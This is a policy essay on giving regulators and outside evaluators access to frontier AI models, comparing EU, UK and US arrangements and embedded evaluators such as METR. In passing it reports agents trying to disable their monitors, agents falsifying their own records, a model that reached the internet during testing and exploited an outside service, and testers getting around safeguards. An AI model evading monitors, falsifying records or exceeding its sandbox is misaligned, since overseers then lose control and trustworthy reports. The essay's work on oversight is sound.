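In an open letter to EU leaders, the Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and researchers including Stuart Russell asked the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also asked the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties currently depend on what developers report about themselves.

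The AI Office is still working out how deep access should work. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluation, in which outside assessors get employee-like access to a developer's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The office suggests assessors might see internal-only models, training data, monitoring systems and incident records, and perhaps get advance notice of new training methods. It also asks how long assessors should stay, who should settle disputes over scope, and when a developer may redact or delay a report.

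The Commission has a legal right to employee-level access and is asking outsiders how to use it. That is reasonable, since hardly anyone had worked with such access before 2026, but it suggests that the office is short of expertise as well as staff.

### Britain's access without a law

Britain's AISI has plenty of expertise but no legal right to test AI models, so its access depends on American developers and the US government. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September 2026 that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. About two weeks later, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI. It wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before companies shared them with partners, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan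 Chronicle, 2026).

The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported in October that the administration had since dropped the request. In December a Foreign Office minister told MPs that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). That may well be true, but events in September showed that a company or a foreign government can interrupt the testing at short notice.

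The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in November that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex. In July the AI minister said that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach but noted that AISI already receives recent models before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

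A British law would have limited effect. The committee notes that the companies behind most of the best models are based in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Britain could make access a condition of selling a model there, but a developer could respond by delaying the model's British release or cancelling it.

Access also doesn't give AISI any say over a release. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer said the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch. The peer said that some of these could have let users extract instructions for producing dangerous substances, and that Anthropic released the model anyway. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models before launch.

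If the peer's account is right, AISI had enough access and skill to find a serious flaw but could not require a delay. Anthropic may have fixed the worst weaknesses first, and testers can probably find some way around the safeguards of almost any model. But under the current arrangements, the company decides which of the remaining flaws are acceptable.

### The United States

The American center, CAISI, also works through voluntary agreements, and its independence has become doubtful. It is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This gets its findings to the government quickly, but it may make it harder for staff to deliver unwelcome ones, especially about companies the administration wants to help or punish.

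The White House is relying mainly on commitments from companies. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September, developers pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. A company could keep that promise by hiring an auditor and showing it very little, unless the government also sets a minimum level of access and requires auditors to share their findings with the government.

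### Evaluators inside the companies

Six METR employees have worked inside Anthropic since October. The company gave them equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. It also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

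Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). In its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR had the right to say that Anthropic had required redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. The published report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

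OpenAI made similar agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Arrangement | What the outsiders can see | Who controls what is left out | What a government receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Office, Article 92 | Up to weights, source code and employee-level access, but no known use so far | The Commission, which must protect business secrets | Everything, since the Commission runs the evaluation |
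| UK AISI | Models that developers choose to submit before release | Developers, by deciding what to submit | AISI's findings, since it is a government body |
| US CAISSI | Whatever its voluntary agreements allow | Developers, through those agreements | Its findings, some of them reported informally to the White House |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, models and documents, much as an employee would | Anthropic, though METR can disclose that it made redactions | The published version |
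| OpenAI's four assessors | What each agreed scope covers | OpenAI, which can also ask for delays | At least the published version |
| White House Accord auditors | Not yet clear | Not yet clear | Not yet clear |

The kinds of access in the table are harder to compare than they look. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock et al., 2026) points out that an outside tester needs access to the model, information about it, and time. The paper proposes three access levels: black-box access with minimal information (level 1), grey-box access with substantial information (level 2), and white-box access with comprehensive information (level 3).

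Article 92 allows the Commission to demand level 3 access. METR's access at Anthropic is harder to classify, because employee-like access doesn't necessarily include the weights. Most staff at a careful company presumably can't copy its best model or train it further. METR's team could therefore know far more about Anthropic than a typical level 3 tester would, but still be unable to run some of the same tests.

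A September letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, set out conditions for such work. The signatories, among them the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, want evaluators to have the same access as the company's internal assessors, freedom to publish, protection from retaliation and direct access to the company's board, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). Board access could matter a lot, because if a manager dismissed an evaluator's warning, the evaluator could take it to people who can overrule the manager. The signatories also want each company to admit several evaluators with different views.

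### The report that Parliament could not read

A government can know that an outside evaluator has important findings and still not get them. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's study of its research. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied a week later that the company would not provide it because the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers (White, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). She accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

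Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day. He acknowledged the reasons for not publishing the material, but pointed out that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

Byrne has the better argument. Anthropic's reason for secrecy is that rivals might learn something from the report, which is a good reason not to publish it but a weak reason to stop the committee from reading it in confidence. The company could fairly worry that politicians might leak it, but it could reduce that risk by letting a few members read the report on its premises, or by letting AISI read it and brief them.

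METR has already done the analysis, so the committee only needs to read an existing document, and more analytic work would not help it. A regulator that relies on embedded evaluators could end up in the same position unless the law entitles it to their unredacted reports.

### Models that companies never release

The AI Act mainly regulates products. Its duties for general-purpose models apply when a company places a model on the European market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. The preamble also excludes models that a company uses purely for internal processes, provided the processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and people's rights aren't affected.

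This is a serious problem for the AI Office, because the summer's incidents happened during tests. In October, legal experts questioned whether the Act applied to these incidents, as Constantin reported. In a similar case, a mistake during testing by the security firm Irregular let a Meta model reach the internet and exploit a weakness in an outside service, according to eWeek. The exemption may therefore cover the activity in which three large developers lost control of what their models could reach.

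The Commission has some possible replies. People familiar with its plans told Bloomberg, as Stanciuc recounts, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, although a lawyer could dispute whether a test that reached the real internet by mistake qualifies. And if an internal model writes much of the code for the products a company sells, the Commission could argue that the model is essential to those products. These arguments are plausible, but no court has ruled on them.

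Employee-level access could fill part of the gap. If the AI Office investigates a released model and its testers get the same access as the staff who built it, they will probably learn about internal models built from the same base. But the regulation requires access to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, so the developer could object if they asked to test an unrelated research model.

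METR can study internal models at Anthropic despite having no legal powers. The AI Office can demand weights, but this power may not cover models that the developer never sells. British law gives regulators no equivalent power, and the American state laws require only summaries of risks that developers have chosen to assess. If companies start keeping their best models for internal use, the AI Office, the public body with the strongest powers, could lose access to the most important models. Outside evaluators such as METR could still study them, but only for as long as the developers allowed it.

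### Theft, secrets and privacy

The most serious objection to deep access is that someone might steal the weights. A thief who obtained a frontier model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards, and nobody could undo the theft. Every extra copy is another target, and a government office may well guard its copy less carefully than the developer does.

But regulators can have access to weights without receiving a copy. The EU regulation doesn't require the weights to leave the developer's servers, and it makes the Commission check experts' security arrangements before appointing them. Six visitors using company equipment add little to the security risk that a large staff already poses.

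The rule on logging could make theft harder to detect. Companies watch for theft partly by recording who does what on their systems. If the Commission has them switch off this logging to keep its tests secret, it also removes the record that would expose a corrupt tester. The regulation allows the switch-off only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. As a compromise, the Commission could keep a sealed log and open it only if someone suspects theft.

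Trade secrets are a different problem because some are short enough to memorise. Someone could learn a useful training trick in a minute and take it to a rival without copying a file. Anthropic says it can't publish some of its safety information because malicious actors could use it or because it is commercially sensitive, like details of computing power and training. A leaked trade secret might also make AI development faster and more dangerous, so companies can cite safety as well as profits when they withhold information.

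EU law deals with this mainly through confidentiality rules. The Commission must not disclose business secrets that it obtains for its formal proceedings, and the experts it appoints must keep what they learn confidential. These rules work fairly well for documents but less well for ideas that people remember. Participants at the January workshop will therefore consider cooling-off periods, which could stop evaluators from moving straight to a competitor.

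Privacy matters most for records of how customers use a model, because chat logs contain medical questions, family quarrels and company plans, while test logs contain few private details. To learn how often a model encourages self-harm, a regulator would need information from customers' conversations, but letting officials read millions of them would be hard to justify.

### Reading records without taking them away

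AI tools can partly address all three objections. A regulator could run an AI tool on the developer's own servers to search the records there, and receive only its answers. The regulator could then learn, for example, how many agents had tried to disable their monitors without holding any transcripts.

A yes-or-no answer can carry at most one bit of information, so a thousand answers carry at most 1,000 bits. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up 8 trillion bits, far too many to leak through the answers. But English text contains very roughly one bit per letter, so a 100-word description of a training trick takes only about 500 bits and would fit. The developer would therefore need to check the questions and object to those about training methods that have nothing to do with safety.

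The same approach protects users fairly well if the tool reports only totals. It should withhold very small totals, since "one user in this town asked about this illness" could identify somebody.

The regulator has to know that the tool was given all the records. It could compare the tool's findings with incidents it knows about from other sources, such as intrusions that the victims detected. If a company withheld a random 5% of its incident records and the regulator knew of 60 incidents, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one of the 60 was missing. But a dishonest company would withhold only the incidents that outsiders hadn't noticed, and the comparison wouldn't reveal that any were missing.

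The tool could also miss incidents, and reading a small random sample would not reveal this. If an official read 300 cleared transcripts and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the cleared transcripts contain an incident. But Anthropic found four incidents in about 481 million transcripts, and a random sample of 300 would have had about one chance in 400,000 of including any of them.

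A better test is for the regulator to write 100 realistic fake transcripts of incidents and mix them in with the real ones. If the tool finds 95 of the fakes, its true success rate on incidents of that kind is probably between about 89% and 98%. The fakes would have to include transcripts written to mislead an AI reader, because the agents at OpenAI falsified some of their own records.

### Doubts about the evaluators

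Technical safeguards don't help if the evaluators are too close to the company. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not independent enough, has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would treat having lived with or dated the people being audited as a conflict of interest.

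Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners fails at its most important point, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners. The funding is also a problem. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it and has said that pooled or government funding would be better.

Gyges is right about authority but perhaps too pessimistic about the value of the evaluators' work. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether Anthropic's models had crossed a warning threshold, which a fully captured evaluator would be very unlikely to do. Readers still can't know which smaller criticisms METR softened or left out. It would be sensible to treat embedded evaluators as a source of information for a regulator, not as a replacement for one.

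Government evaluators also have weaknesses, as CAISI's informal reporting to the White House suggests. The EU's rules on experts' contracts reduce the risk that experts depend on companies, but exclude some of the most experienced people. Having several evaluators with different funders would probably do more good than trying to find one that is above suspicion.

### A regulator with full access

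Even if the AI Office ordered everything that Article 92 allows and the developer complied, the process could take too long. If the developer had two weeks to provide access and testing took four, the minimum 21 days for the company's response would bring the total to nine weeks, not counting the time needed to write the findings. By then the developer might already have released a newer model. The Commission's power to order interim measures would help in an emergency, but officials may hesitate to keep a popular product off the market on preliminary evidence.

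The office would also have trouble using AI, its cheapest source of labour. It couldn't safely send one company's secret records to a rival's AI service, and using the developer's own model would mean relying on it to assess the company that made it. The office would be left with open models run on computers it controls or inspects. These usually trail the best closed models, so the AI doing the analysis would tend to be weaker than the systems being studied. This matters more as access deepens, because the office can send public documents to any AI service but not weights or raw logs.

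Skilled people would be scarce as well. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Repeatable tests are especially important to a public authority because if a second team can't reproduce a worrying result, the developer will call it a fluke, and a court may agree.

The office would also need to know what it was looking for. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put the lack of defined harms and acceptable risks first in its list of gaps in British oversight, ahead of the lack of access powers. An official might learn from the weights and logs that a model helps with a dangerous task in one attempt out of 500 when testers try hard. Better access or more analysis cannot settle whether that is too often. Someone with the authority has to set the limit, preferably before the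 test.
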